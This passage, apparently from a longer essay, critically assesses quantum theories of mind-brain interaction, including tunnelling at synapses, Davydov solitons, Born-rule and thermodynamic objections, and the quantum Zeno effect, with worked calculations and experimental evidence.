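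Stapp could reply that the collisions are also quantum events. A small error in the aim of a billiard ball grows each time the ball strikes another, and the quantum uncertainty in an ion's position should grow in the same way. Collisions in a liquid are so frequent that this uncertainty probably reaches the size of a molecule within picoseconds. If so, quantum mechanics does not determine in advance which ions will reach a sensor. Schwartz and colleagues say that calcium is only an example and that their theory needs just "some large quantum" effect in the brain. They also accept that decoherence is strong there, but say that it turns the brain's state into a mixture of nearly classical alternatives and that a mind still has to act on that mixture.

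Smith's objection largely does not apply to this broader argument, because Stapp does not need any one particle to control a vesicle. He needs the brain to have many possible futures, and several random ions can produce those as well as one can. But the same reasoning applies to a glass of water, whose molecules also collide in ways that quantum theory does not fully determine. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that synapses are especially suited to receiving a mind's influence, so that reason has to come from the rest of Stapp's theory.

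### What temperature can reveal

Changing the temperature can help to show whether heat or tunnelling drives a reaction. By Arrhenius's law, a reaction that relies on heat slows steeply as it cools, whereas the rate of tunnelling through a fixed barrier hardly changes. On a plot of the logarithm of the rate against 1/T, the first gives a sloping line and the second a nearly flat one. Many reactions show both: the line slopes at high temperatures and levels off when it becomes too cold for particles to get over the barrier.

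For a smoothly rounded barrier, the change happens at around

T_c = ħω/(2πk_B)

Here ω is the angular frequency at which the particle would oscillate if the barrier were turned upside down to make a valley. It is higher for a lighter particle or a narrower barrier. For a hydrogen atom and the barrier from the last section, 1 ångström wide and 0.1 electronvolts high, T_c is about 100 kelvin, so at body temperature (310 kelvin) the atom mostly goes over the barrier. For an electron and the same barrier, T_c is about 4,500 kelvin, so tunnelling dominates in any living thing.

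Transmitter release at synapses is very sensitive to temperature. In 1965 Bernard Katz and Ricardo Miledi found that, where a frog's nerve meets its muscle, the delay between a nerve impulse and the release of transmitter roughly triples with each 10 °C of cooling. If a single reaction set this delay, its Arrhenius barrier would be about 0.8 electronvolts.

The measurement counts against any theory in which tunnelling through a fixed barrier is the slowest step. It is much less damaging to Beck and Eccles's theory, because their trigger takes picoseconds, while the delay lasts a good part of a millisecond or more and depends on how fast channels open, calcium binds and membranes fuse. Those steps could slow down threefold while the tunnelling rate stayed the same. Their trigger determines how often an impulse causes release, so the relevant measurement is how release probability varies with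 temperature. Warming also shortens the nerve impulse, which changes how much calcium enters, so an experimenter would need to control the calcium directly, for instance by freeing it inside the terminal with a flash of light. Even if release probability still varied with temperature, that would not rule out tunnelling, because in the electron-transfer version the protein's thermal motion can affect the rate.

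Replacing hydrogen with deuterium, which is twice as heavy, is another way to look for tunnelling. The 2025 preprint *Quantum Tunneling–Gated Vesicle Fusion* proposes a model in which an electron and a proton prime the vesicle by moving together, the proton by tunnelling. A mechanical barrier then gradually softens until the membranes merge. In this model, some vesicles slip back from the primed state, which accounts for the long delays experimenters sometimes record. With the example barrier above, a deuterium atom would tunnel about 300 times less often than a hydrogen atom, though the effect in a real protein depends on its own barrier.

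This model comes closer than Beck's version to connecting electron transfer with the known machinery. So far, the evidence for it is that its curves resemble recorded delays after it is calibrated to give an early fusion probability of about 0.20. A model without tunnelling could presumably fit the same delays. An isotope experiment would be more informative, but heavy water also affects ion channels and hydrogen bonds throughout the cell, so slower release in heavy water would not by itself show that a proton tunnels in the fusion machinery.

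### A vibration that moves along a protein

Since at least 2012, Georgiev and Glazebrook have proposed that a Davydov soliton triggers release by starting the zipping of the SNARE proteins. A Davydov soliton is a vibration that stays trapped in a protein helix because the helix deforms around it.

Much of a SNARE complex consists of α-helices, in which the protein chain coils like a spring. Each peptide group along the chain has a carbon–oxygen bond that can vibrate with an energy of about 0.2 electronvolts, called the amide I vibration. Hydrogen bonds link the peptide groups into three lines, or spines, that run the length of the helix. A vibration in one group can pass to the next, and it also deforms the nearby hydrogen bonds. This deformation lowers the vibration's energy, which tends to keep the vibration where it is. If the vibration and the deformation travel together without spreading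 out, they form a soliton.

Georgiev and Glazebrook (2019), in *Quantum tunneling of Davydov solitons through massive barriers*, model a single spine with two equations for each peptide group n. In the symmetrical case, these are:

iħ daₙ/dt = −J(aₙ₊₁ + aₙ₋₁) + χ(bₙ₊₁ − bₙ₋₁)aₙ

M d²bₙ/dt² = w(bₙ₊₁ − 2bₙ + bₙ₋₁) + χ(|aₙ₊₁|² − |aₙ₋₁|²)

Here aₙ is the amplitude for finding the vibration at group n, and bₙ is how far that group has moved from its usual position. J (0.97 millielectronvolts, or thousandths of an electronvolt) determines how easily the vibration passes to a neighbouring group. The hydrogen bonds act as springs of stiffness w (13 newtons per metre), M is the mass of a group, and χ (35 piconewtons) measures how strongly the vibration and the deformation affect each other.

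In Georgiev's account, synaptotagmin clamps the SNARE complex, creating a barrier to the soliton. Calcium loosens the clamp, the soliton becomes more likely to tunnel past it, and the helices zip up. The 2019 simulations represent a clamp by making three neighbouring groups much heavier, which gives a barrier about 1.35 nanometres wide on a spine of 40 groups that is 18 nanometres long. Georgiev and Glazebrook tried masses of up to 1,500 times that of an average amino acid for each heavy group. A soliton initially spread over five groups bounced once off a barrier of 300 amino-acid masses before it got through, and twice off one of 600. A soliton spread over seven groups got through a barrier of 1,000 after one bounce, while one spread over three broke up after about 100 picoseconds of bouncing. Crossing a barrier of 200 masses took between 16 and 24.5 picoseconds, depending on how symmetrically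 the vibration pulls on the bonds to either side.

This differs from ordinary tunnelling through a hill of potential energy. The mass M appears only in the equation for the deformation, so the heavy groups do not directly obstruct the vibration. They obstruct the soliton because they move too slowly for the deformation to keep up. The simulated barriers may also be too easy to cross. A synaptotagmin molecule has about 420 amino acids, so if its whole mass rested on three groups, each would carry about 140. In the least symmetrical case, the five-group soliton crossed a barrier of 400 without bouncing. A clamp that worked only by its mass would not keep a resting synapse closed unless something else prevented solitons from forming until an impulse arrived.

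Georgiev takes the measured average release probability of cortical synapses, 0.35 with a spread of 0.23, as the probability p in Beck and Eccles's superposition. He suggests that different barriers explain the variation between synapses. That may be so, but nobody has measured the barriers, and one could get any probability by choosing the right barrier.

By a rough calculation, an ordinary particle with the soliton's mass, about 5% of a proton's, would tunnel through a barrier 1.35 nanometres wide on 35% of attempts only if the top of the barrier were about 0.06 millielectronvolts above the particle's energy. For a 1% chance, the top would have to be about 1.2 millielectronvolts above it. The thermal energy k_BT at body temperature is 27 millielectronvolts, so a particle in thermal equilibrium with the protein would usually have enough energy to go over the barrier. A soliton is not quite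 such a particle, but anyone who argues from its small mass that it tunnels should also explain why heat does not carry it across.

The model needs a rule for how a vesicle's SNARE complexes cooperate before it can convert a tunnelling probability into a release probability. Suppose six complexes each receive a soliton and succeed independently. An overall release probability of 0.35 then requires each complex to succeed 7% of the time if one success is enough to open the vesicle, but 84% of the time if all six must succeed.

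### Do these solitons survive at body temperature?

The 2019 simulations of barriers left out heat, which matters a great deal because the deformation binds the vibration only weakly. With Georgiev and Glazebrook's values, concentrating one quantum of vibration (the smallest amount possible) on a single group lowers its energy by at most χ²/w, or about 0.6 millielectronvolts. Thermal energy is about 45 times larger. Several quanta together are bound more strongly, since the binding grows with the square of their number.

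Georgiev and Glazebrook (2022), in *Thermal stability of solitons in protein α-helices*, added random thermal forces to the equations and simulated both a single spine and a full helix with three. Georgiev, Tasinov and colleagues (2026), in *Reduced Gibbs free energy supply hinders brain information processing during mental fatigue*, repeated the full-helix simulation with two and three quanta. The results at 310 kelvin were:

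| Model | Quanta | Lifetime (picoseconds) | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single spine, 2022 | 1 | about 4 | little time to travel |
| Single spine, 2022 | 2 | about 10 | stuck where it formed |
| Single spine, 2022 | 3 or more | about 20 | stuck where it formed |
| Full helix, 2022 | 3 | over 30 | length of an 18-nanometre helix |
| Full helix, 2026 | 2 | about 20 | under 19 nanometres |
| Full helix, 2026 | 3 | at least 50 | up to 45 nanometres |

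The solitons in the barrier simulations had one quantum in a single spine. By these figures, such a soliton lasts about 4 picoseconds at body temperature and travels perhaps three or four groups. It would need more than 30 picoseconds to reach the barrier, and at least 16 more to cross even a barrier of 200 masses. The tunnelling results therefore cannot simply be applied to a living synapse, where the SNARE model requires a soliton with three quanta to cross a clamp in a full helix at 310 kelvin.

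Even the longer lifetimes may be large overestimates. In all these simulations, the vibration can spread out, but the equations keep the total number of quanta fixed. In a real protein, an amide I vibration also loses energy to other vibrations. *Ultrafast energy relaxation dynamics of amide I vibrations* describes how chemists measure this loss in a peptide at the surface of a lipid membrane. One infrared pulse excites the vibration, and another tracks how it fades. The energy first leaves the amide I vibration and then spreads as heat over about 10 picoseconds. In peptide experiments, the first stage typically takes around 1 picosecond. At that rate, a given quantum has about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of lasting 30 picoseconds.

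The soliton could avoid this if self-trapping slowed the loss of energy. Xie, Redlich and colleagues, in *Hidden harmonic quantum states in proteins*, revisit infrared experiments that looked for long-lived trapped vibrations in a protein rich in α-helices. They found a puzzlingly large response in a very narrow band of frequencies, but think the effects probably don't matter biologically. Freedman and Tuszynski (2024), in *Study of the Myosin Relay Helix Peptide by Molecular Dynamics Simulations*, say earlier work has ruled out long-lived self-trapping at biological temperatures.

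The vibration may still have a more modest role. Freedman and Tuszynski studied a helix from myosin, the protein that drives muscle contraction, dissolved in an alcohol that helps it keep its shape. Between 0.5 and 1 picosecond after the infrared pulse, the relative heights of two peaks in its spectrum changed, which suggests that the vibration may affect the helix's shape. In their simulations, the bent and straight forms differed in energy by only about 2 k_BT, so a small disturbance might switch the helix from one to the other. *Intrinsic Localized Modes in Proteins* also reports brief soliton-like disturbances in simulations that followed every atom. They lasted about 0.4 picoseconds, occurred about 0.05% of the time, and might occasionally help a protein cross an energy barrier. But they deformed the protein's main chain, so they are not direct evidence about Davydov's vibrations.

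A short push near the clamp would be easier to defend than a soliton that travels the length of a helix, but it would still need energy. Georgiev and Glazebrook get three quanta from the roughly 0.6 electronvolts released by splitting a molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel. At a synapse, cells spend ATP on preparing vesicles and, after fusion, on pulling the SNARE complexes apart for reuse. A primed vesicle can wait seconds or longer for an impulse, by which time any soliton from those steps would have disappeared. Heat alone would give a particular peptide group one quantum about 1 time in 1,800 and three about 1 time in 6 billion. If the model relied on heat for its quanta, thermal chance would determine when the trigger was available, which Beck and Eccles wanted tunnelling to avoid.

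The SNAREs may also lack the helical structure that a soliton requires. According to the Lindau lecture, the parts of the SNARE proteins that zip together are naturally unfolded and become helices as they assemble. A Davydov soliton can travel only where the hydrogen bonds of a helix already exist. In a partly zipped complex, much of the unzipped stretch would lack these bonds, so a soliton that got past the clamp might be unable to travel further.

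## Can a mind steer random events without breaking physical law?

Beck and Eccles's proposal conflicts with the Born rule because it needs an intention to make a synapse release transmitter more often than its physical state implies. Suppose the rule gives a 30% chance of release per impulse, but the movement a person wills requires release on 60% of impulses. The movement won't happen if release follows the rule, so the intention would have to raise the rate above what the rule allows. Cucu counts the Born rule as a law of nature, so a mind could exceed the rule's limits only by breaking a law.

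Using more synapses does not help a mind that obeys the rule, because about 30% of them will still release whatever the person wants. Cucu considers another solution, in which many different brain states produce the same action. But if three of four equally likely outcomes raise the arm, it goes up 75% of the time, whether the person wants to raise it or keep it still.

Goff, in *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?*, makes the same point about probabilities in general. They constrain choices as much as deterministic laws do, since a deterministic law is one that gives some result a probability of 1.

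### How many impulses would reveal the change?

A rise from 0.3 to 0.6 would soon be obvious. In 60 impulses the Born rule predicts 18 releases, give or take 3.5. If the person's intention doubled the probability, there would be about 36, which is five standard deviations too many. Particle physicists usually require that much before they announce a discovery. For a rise of δ above 0.3, the expected excess reaches five standard deviations after n impulses, where

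n = 25 × 0.3 × 0.7 / δ²

| Release probability while willing | Impulses needed | Time at 10 impulses a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | about 60 | 6 seconds |
| 0.35 | 2,100 | 3.5 minutes |
| 0.31 | 52,500 | about 90 minutes |

The last row matters because a mind that acted on many synapses together would need only a slight bias at each. An experimenter could also pool 1,000 synapses and detect a bias of one percentage point after about 53 impulses at each.

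The experimenter must count releases and also show that the physical state alone would have given 30%, which is harder. A brain preparing a movement differs physically from one at rest, and chemical signals such as serotonin can change vesicle release. Nobody can calculate a synapse's release probability from its quantum state accurately enough to rule out such causes. A violation of the Born rule in the brain could therefore have escaped notice, though this is no reason to think that one occurs.

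### Could a mind hide the change?

A mind might control only when releases happen, while keeping their overall frequency at 30%. Masi argues in *Quantum Indeterminacy and Libertarian Panpsychism* that an agent with access to the order of events could use quantum randomness without changing the probability distributions.

Suppose the Born rule gives each impulse at a synapse a 30% chance of causing a release, and the synapse receives 1,000 impulses, 100 of them while the person is willing a movement. The mind could keep the total at the expected 300 by arranging for 60 releases among those 100 impulses and 240 among the other 900. But anyone who sorted the impulses by whether the person was willing the movement would find releases on 60% of one group and 27% of the other, while the Born rule predicts about 30% in both. This reordering would go unnoticed only if nobody could tell independently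 when the person was willing the movement.

*Agent Choice via Quantum Flux in Living Systems* (Kastner, 2026) offers a different reply, based on an argument from *The Born Rule and Free Will* (2016). Kastner imagines a bacterium choosing whether to move right or left. In a simplified version, three molecules can each be in one of three "ready" states, and the bacterium can measure a molecule's spin along any of three directions. A result of "up" sends the bacterium right and "down" sends it left. When the bacterium faces the same choice again, a different molecule, state or measurement may settle it. Kastner argues that the bacterium could therefore keep choosing right without violating the Born rule, which applies only to a particular state and measurement.

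This does not work, because the rule assigns a probability to each measurement, even one that is never repeated. If 100 choices depend on 100 different states, each with a 50% chance of "up", the rule predicts about 50 moves to the right, give or take 5. The probability of 100 out of 100 is about 10⁻³⁰, the same as for 100 different coins tossed once each. Kastner accepts that the violation could be observable with only three molecules, and relies on real cells having vastly more. Having more molecules would make the violation harder to find but would not remove it.

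Kastner compares the changing quantum states to the microstates of a gas, the possible detailed arrangements of its molecules. But physicists predict what a gas will do by adding up the probabilities of its microstates, so the comparison counts against Kastner's conclusion. The bacterium could do better without breaking physical law by choosing measurements that favour "up", but then its control would come from that choice, as in Stapp's proposal.

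### Selecting an outcome without changing its probability

In *Mental intervention in quantum scattering of ions without violating conservation laws*, Summhammer (2024) considers it unfortunate that Beck and Eccles spoke of raising the probability of release, and thinks they meant something else. Raising it would require a change in how the particle and the barrier interact. In the earlier example of a trigger that makes 20 attempts at a barrier, raising the probability from 0.3 to 0.6 would require reducing the gap between the particle's energy and the top of the barrier by about two-fifths. Summhammer says a mind could do this only by adding energy or by altering constants such as the electron's charge, which would violate conservation laws.

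He proposes that the mind instead selects an outcome that was already possible. Even if a particle gets through a barrier only once in a billion attempts, the successful attempt could come early. He compares this to a single atom of uranium-238, which has a half-life of 4.5 billion years. The atom has about a 2 in 100 trillion chance of decaying within the next hour, but its decay in that hour would break no physical law.

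The distinction holds for a single event. The Born rule allows any outcome with a probability above zero, and selecting one doesn't change the barrier. But people act on their intentions thousands of times a day. If a mind regularly selected improbable outcomes, they would occur more often than the Born rule allows in practice. Summhammer acknowledges that if supposedly rare events happen too often, physicists should question the theory that predicts they are rare. His distinction helps with the conservation of energy but does not solve the problem with the Born rule.

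### Steering ions at the axon hillock

Summhammer's own model places the mind's action at the axon hillock, where a neuron's impulse starts, rather than at the synapse. The inside of a resting neuron is at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside, and an impulse begins when this rises to about −55. In the model, the mind has to produce this 15-millivolt rise by moving ions.

Ions in a cell continually collide with water molecules. Viewed from the frame in which an ion and its collision partner have equal and opposite momenta, their state just after a collision is

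state = Σ wⱼ |kⱼ, −kⱼ⟩

where kⱼ is the ion's momentum in outcome j and wⱼ is the amplitude for that outcome. Each outcome sends the pair off in a different direction, and each conserves energy, momentum and angular momentum. Without a mind, the superposition collapses at random in well under a picosecond, with the usual Born probabilities. When a mind intervenes, it selects the direction it wants, however small wⱼ is. It also has to time the collapse, since decoherence alone would not produce one.

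To estimate how many ions a mind would have to steer, Summhammer modelled a cylinder of axon 4 micrometres long and 4 micrometres across. He placed negative charges at random inside it and an equal number of positive charges in a layer outside, then adjusted the number to match the resting and threshold voltages. He needed about 8,300 charges on each side for the resting voltage and about 6,500 for the threshold, so about 1,800 positive ions would have to cross the membrane to get from one to the other.

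Moving charges across the membrane would disturb the balance that the cell's ion pumps maintain, so he also considered moving them sideways, into a neighbouring section of the same size. This would take about 3,800 charges, half of them positive ones outside the membrane and half negative ones inside. The distances involved are small; in a tenth of a second, a sodium ion typically diffuses about 2.5 micrometres and a potassium ion 3.7, and an ion steered in one direction could go much further.

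The two sections together contain 30,400 of these charges. If each were equally likely to be in either section, the number in one would have a standard deviation of about 87. Moving 3,800 would shift that number by about 43 standard deviations, and Summhammer puts the probability of this at around 10⁻⁴⁰⁴. The later ions have to move against an electric force, which turns some of their kinetic energy into electrical energy and cools the fluid by about 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ °C.

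### Are a few thousand ions enough?

Summhammer was surprised that the number was so small, and checked it against a silicon diode, a junction between two differently treated layers of silicon. Raising the voltage across the junction from 500 to 515 millivolts requires about 72 more doping atoms (the impurities that supply its charges) per cubic micrometre in each layer. His model requires a few tens of ions per cubic micrometre, and he takes the similarity as support. But nearby mobile charges balance most of the charge on the doping atoms, so the number of doping atoms does not measure how many charges must be separated to produce a voltage.

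The membrane's capacitance, which measures how much charge it holds per volt, is a better check. Summhammer uses the standard value of 1 microfarad per square centimetre to calculate an energy of 1.13 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and notes that this is close to the 2.16 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules in his model. But the first figure is for one square micrometre of membrane, and his cylinder has about 50. At the same capacitance, a change of 15 millivolts over the whole surface requires

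0.5 × 10⁻¹² farads × 0.015 volts ≈ 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ coulombs

or about 47,000 ions, 26 times as many as he found. The discrepancy arises because he spread the charges through the fluid. In a real cell, the unbalanced charges gather against the two faces of a membrane a few nanometres thick, where each pair contributes much less voltage.

With this correction, the sideways version would need about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, and the cooling would be roughly 10⁻⁷ °C, still far too little to measure in a living cell. The energy is about 26,000 times k_BT, so the chance of this happening by itself would be below 10⁻¹¹⁰⁰⁰.

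The mind could act much more easily if it influenced only cells that were already about to fire, which is close to what Eccles suggested in the early 1950s. Thermal noise moves the voltage across a patch of membrane this size by about 0.1 millivolts, so a cell within that distance of its threshold could fire through an ordinary fluctuation. Each intervention would then require only a mildly improbable event, but these events would have to match the person's intentions again and again, and the Born rule gives no reason to expect this.

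### Energy when a superposition collapses

Summhammer's use of collisions avoids Cucu's objection that collapse can change a system's energy. One response to that objection is that energy is conserved on average over many identical systems. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of collapsing to an energy of 1 unit and a 70% chance of collapsing to 0. The average energy is 0.3 units before collapse and stays at 0.3 afterwards if the results follow the Born rule. A mind that raised the 30% to 60% would raise the average after collapse to 0.6. Under this account, breaking the Born rule can also violate energy conservation.

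In Summhammer's collisions, every outcome has the same total energy, so the mind can select any of them without changing that total. He also defended energy conservation in *Comment on "Energy Non-Conservation in Quantum Mechanics"* (2022), where he examined a proposed two-spin experiment meant to show energy changing with the result of a measurement. He traced the apparent change to an unjustified approximation and found that, in a full analysis, every outcome conserves energy. That analysis covers one experiment and does not settle whether energy is conserved in every theory of collapse. Cucu points out that collapses in the Ghirardi–Rimini–Weber theory fail to conserve energy even on average, and that physicists have not rejected the theory for that reason.

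### The second law of thermodynamics

Summhammer accepts that his model conflicts with the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of an isolated system tends to increase. Entropy is S = k_B ln W, where W is the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same on a large scale. Ions spread evenly through a fluid have far more arrangements than ions gathered on one side, so steering them to one side lowers the entropy.

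He argues that this is not a strict violation, because the second law is statistical and allows entropy to fall by chance. But he also says one could rightly call it a violation if it were improbable enough, and suggests a threshold at least as strict as the five standard deviations used in particle physics. His model exceeds that threshold by a factor of more than eight.

Morowitz (1987), in *The Mind Body Problem and The Second Law of Thermodynamics*, had already raised this problem for dualism in general. If a mind cannot supply energy, it can act only by choosing between alternatives with the same energy. To start an impulse, it would have to know which ions and membrane molecules to move. Morowitz compares such a mind to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that opens and shuts a small door between two chambers of gas so that fast molecules collect on one side and slow ones on the other.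 Without doing any work, the demon creates a temperature difference that could drive an engine.

The physicist Léon Brillouin argued in 1951 that the demon cannot succeed because it has to see the molecules. The chamber is full of thermal radiation, so the demon needs photons with more energy than k_BT to tell a molecule from the background, and using them raises entropy at least as much as the sorting lowers it. A nonphysical mind that knew where the ions were without measuring them would avoid this increase. Morowitz concluded that a dualist must either give up the second law or restrict it to situations that do not involve minds.

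Physicists now generally think that Maxwell's demon must increase entropy when it erases its memory, rather than when it observes the molecules. This does not help the dualist, because a nonphysical mind has no physical memory to erase. The problem remains even if, as Summhammer proposes, the mind selects outcomes without first gathering information, because the ions still end up sorted with no compensating increase in entropy elsewhere.

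Burns (2012), in *The Action of Consciousness and the Uncertainty Principle*, proposes a similar mechanism with the same consequence. In her model, consciousness gives a direction to the small random fluctuations of water molecules, and collisions amplify the effect. About 80 water molecules moving together would have enough energy to break one chemical bond. Burns assumes that five bonds must break to open a sodium channel and that five channels must open to start an impulse, so an impulse would require 2,000 molecules, or 4,000 including those they collide with. She agrees that this contradicts the second law of thermodynamics as it stands, and suggests extending the law to cover consciousness.

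### Wilson's energy-time argument

Some interactionists have hoped that a mind could add a little energy to the brain so briefly that the uncertainty principle would hide it. The relevant form of the principle is

ΔE Δt ≥ ħ/2

On this view, a mind could supply an energy ΔE without detection if the product of ΔE and the time Δt stayed below about ħ/2. David Wilson tested this idea in a 1999 paper. According to Burns, he examined several ways of starting a nerve impulse and found that none fits within the limit.

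Cucu cites Wilson's result that a mind could break a hydrogen bond undetected only if it took less than 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. The bond energy is about 20 kilojoules per mole, or 3.3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per bond. Dividing ħ by this energy gives Wilson's figure, and using ħ/2 halves it. An ion channel takes about a millisecond to operate, which is hundreds of billions of times longer.

The calculation can also start from the time and give the energy. Discover's *Could quantum mechanics save the soul?* quotes the neuroscientist Peter Clarke as saying that 10 milliseconds allows an energy of about 5.2 × 10⁻³⁰ joules, some 200,000 times too little to disrupt a van der Waals interaction, the weakest kind of bond. Cucu repeats both figures, but both are wrong. Dividing ħ/2 by 10 milliseconds gives 5.3 × 10⁻³³ joules, a thousand times less; the quoted energy corresponds to 10 microseconds. A van der Waals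 bond has an energy of roughly 0.5 to 5 kilojoules per mole, so the allowed energy is actually too small by a factor of between 160 billion and 1.6 trillion. Clarke also says that thermal energy exceeds the hidden energy by nine orders of magnitude, but the correct figure is twelve.

The corrected figures strengthen the case against a mind that pushes on molecules, but not against one that selects outcomes, because selecting outcomes adds no energy that would need to be hidden. The uncertainty principle also does not permit borrowing energy, since the probabilities of an isolated quantum system's possible energies stay constant over time. Clarke (2014), in *Neuroscience, quantum indeterminism and the Cartesian soul*, allows that other forms of quantum indeterminism can be much larger than the kind he calculated, but says nobody has shown that they play a role in the brain.

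### How Summhammer would look for a mind's influence

Summhammer proposes testing for events that are practically impossible without a mind. The cooling is too small to measure, so he suggests recording voltages. An experimenter would look for a neuron that fires when a person reports making a choice, even though its inputs do not account for the firing. The experimenter would have to record from both the neuron and the cells that feed into it, which may number in the thousands, because the effect of an unrecorded input would look just like a mental intervention.

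Even a clear result would allow two interpretations. A mind might have moved the ions, or an unknown physical process might make them scatter in a particular direction when the neuron is connected to others in a certain way. Summhammer thinks the physical explanation might become very complicated.

His second proposed test would avoid the neuron's inputs by placing a tiny capsule of salt solution close to an axon hillock and checking for a voltage across the capsule when the person makes a choice. A solid-state sensor, in which only electrons move, might also work. The test needs the extra assumption that the mind influences a region around the neuron as well as the neuron itself, so a negative result would count only against that assumption. A positive result would be hard to dismiss if the experimenter could show that the neuron's own electric field had not produced the voltage.

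Summhammer asks why a mind could not bypass neurons and steer the air molecules around a piece of candy to lift it to the person's mouth. He answers that the nervous system is where information about the candy and the possible actions is physically present, so a mind would most plausibly act there. This is a reasonable guess, but the collision model itself does not confine a mind to the nervous system.

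### Laws that hold only where minds do not act

A dualist can accept that minds change how often quantum outcomes occur and deny that this refutes dualism. Goff suggests that physical laws may describe what happens when nothing else interferes. The Born rule would then give the correct probabilities for a synapse left to itself, and a mind that changed them would be an additional cause. Pinto, in *Can non-random collapses of the wavefunction enable libertarian free will?*, likewise accepts non-random collapses in the cortex and says experiments could test for them. Stapp's later work moves toward a similar view.

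Other dualists point to the limits of the evidence. Horowitz, in *The Law of the Conservation of Energy is Unwarranted*, argues that experiments have shown energy conservation only in interactions between physical things. *Is the Physical Causally Closed?* adds that there is little or no direct evidence from inside living brains. One could say the same of the Born rule, which physicists have tested mainly on simple systems in laboratories.

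This reply is consistent, and no existing experiment disproves it. But a brain consists of the same kinds of particles as everything else, and the lack of a precise test inside the brain is not evidence that they behave differently there. Cucu is willing to accept exceptions to physical laws, but thinks the dualist must still explain what laws of nature are if they can fail in this way. The theory of Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber can treat its random collapses as a basic law, but a dualist who wants the mind to act independently cannot treat the mind's choices that way.

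The reply also removes much of the reason for turning to quantum theory, which was that a mind could act through chance without breaking any law. If the Born rule can have exceptions where minds act, so can the laws of motion and electromagnetism, and the mind no longer needs random events. Mohrhoff (1997) argues in *Interactionism, energy conservation, and the violation of physical laws* that interactionism implies departures from physical law even if quantum events are random. He holds that these departures are best described as changes that the conscious self makes to the electromagnetic forces between particles, and that no mathematical law would govern those changes.

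## How would repeated mental observation hold a brain state in place?

Stapp's proposal relies on the quantum Zeno effect, in which frequent measurement slows a system's change. Physicists have measured this effect in ions, atoms and superconducting circuits. No experiment has shown that a mind can produce it, so Stapp has to assume it can.

### Why frequent measurement slows change

Suppose a physicist prepares a system in some state and checks a little later whether it is still there. At first, the amplitude for having left grows in proportion to the time t, so the probability, which is its square, grows as t². *Quantum Zeno dynamics and quantum Zeno subspaces* (2007) gives the probability that the system is still in its starting state as

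p(t) ≈ 1 − (t/τ)², where τ = ħ/ΔE

ΔE is the spread of energies in the starting state. Physicists call τ the Zeno time, and it gets shorter as the spread gets wider.

Now suppose the physicist makes N checks, evenly spaced over the same period. Each time the answer is yes, the system is back in its starting state and its evolution begins afresh, as *All you ever wanted to know about the quantum Zeno effect* (2013) explains. The chance that every check finds it there is

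[1 − (t/Nτ)²]^N ≈ 1 − t²/(Nτ²)

which approaches 1 as N increases. If t is a tenth of τ, a single check at the end finds that the system has left 1% of the time. Ten checks over the same period each find this only 0.01% of the time, or about 0.1% in total.

In the density matrix of a two-state system, probability can pass from one diagonal entry to the other only through the off-diagonal entries, which start at zero and take time to build up. Each measurement resets them to zero, whether or not anyone reads the result, so frequent measurements slow the transfer.

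Greenfield, Kamal and colleagues (2025), in *Tutorial*, work through the example of a qubit, a system with two states, that an outside field drives back and forth between them. If it starts in |1⟩, its state after a time t is

state = cos(Ωt/2) |1⟩ − i sin(Ωt/2) |0⟩

where Ω measures how fast the field drives it. Left alone, the qubit flips completely to |0⟩ by the time t = π/Ω. With N evenly spaced measurements in that time, each finds it still in |1⟩ with probability cos²(π/2N), provided the one before did. The chance that all of them do is therefore cos^(2N)(π/2N). Some qubits leave and come back, so the chance of finding the qubit in |1⟩ at the last measurement, whatever the earlier ones found, can be a little higher. It is ½[1 + cos^N(π/N)].

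| Measurements during the flip | In the starting state every time | In the starting state at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

### From paradox to experiment

Baidyanath Misra and George Sudarshan made the effect famous in 1977 with a paper called "The Zeno's paradox in quantum theory", which showed that a system under infinitely frequent ideal measurement would never leave its starting state. The title refers to the Greek philosopher Zeno of Elea, who argued that an arrow in flight cannot move because at each instant it is at rest. The result seemed to conflict with experience, because an unstable particle crossing a bubble chamber decays even though the track it leaves looks like continuous observation. Itano, in *Perspectives on the quantum Zeno paradox*, explains that the interactions that make the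 track are too infrequent to change the particle's lifetime.

In 1990 Itano and three colleagues published the experiment that physicists most often call a demonstration of the quantum Zeno effect. They trapped about 5,000 beryllium ions, put them all in one energy level (level 1), and applied a radio-frequency field just long enough to drive them to another (level 2). While the field was on, they fired short laser pulses at the ions. An ion in level 1 absorbs this light, re-emits it and returns to level 1, while an ion in level 2 does not respond. Each pulse therefore distinguishes the two levels, as a measurement would. In theory, the share of ions that reach level 2 falls from 100% with one pulse to 38% with four, 13% with 16 and 4% with 64. The results agreed reasonably well with the theory, and better once the calculation allowed for the length of the pulses and the laser's tendency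 to shift ions between levels. Ions that started in level 2 also tended to stay there, even though ions in that level scatter no light.

Some critics objected that nobody had recorded the light from the intermediate pulses, and others that the experiment did not require wavefunction collapse. Itano replies that recording the light would not change the predicted results, and that any interpretation of quantum mechanics that gives the same predictions is sufficient. For the Zeno effect, a measurement is any interaction that interrupts the system's evolution in the right way. *Dynamical Consequences of Strong Entanglement* also treats the effect as not requiring collapse.

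This reply is convincing, but it means that the experiments don't support the idea that conscious observation has a special power, because laser pulses kept the ions in their state without help from a mind. At most, the experiments indicate what a mind's observations could do if they acted on a brain as the pulses acted on the ions.

Later experiments showed the effect in other systems. In 2001 Fischer, Gutiérrez-Medina and Raizen slowed the tunnelling of atoms out of a standing wave of light. *Quantum Zeno effect in the strong measurement regime of circuit quantum electrodynamics* (2015) describes an experiment in which a superconducting qubit was measured continuously while a field drove it. The experimenters could detect individual jumps between the qubit's two states, and found that measurement made the jumps rarer.

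Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Zeno Effect in the Spatial Evolution of a Single Atom*, released a single cold atom from a laser trap for 45 microseconds and briefly switched the trap back on N times in that time. With pulses of 0.4 microseconds, the chance of losing the atom fell roughly as 1/N, from about 21% with 10 pulses to nearly zero with 30. Pulses of 5 microseconds worked less well because they gave the atom time to move inside the trap. This is weaker evidence for the Zeno effect than the ion experiment, because the trap also pulls on the atom, and switching it on often enough could hold even a particle that obeyed classical physics.

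### When measurement speeds up change

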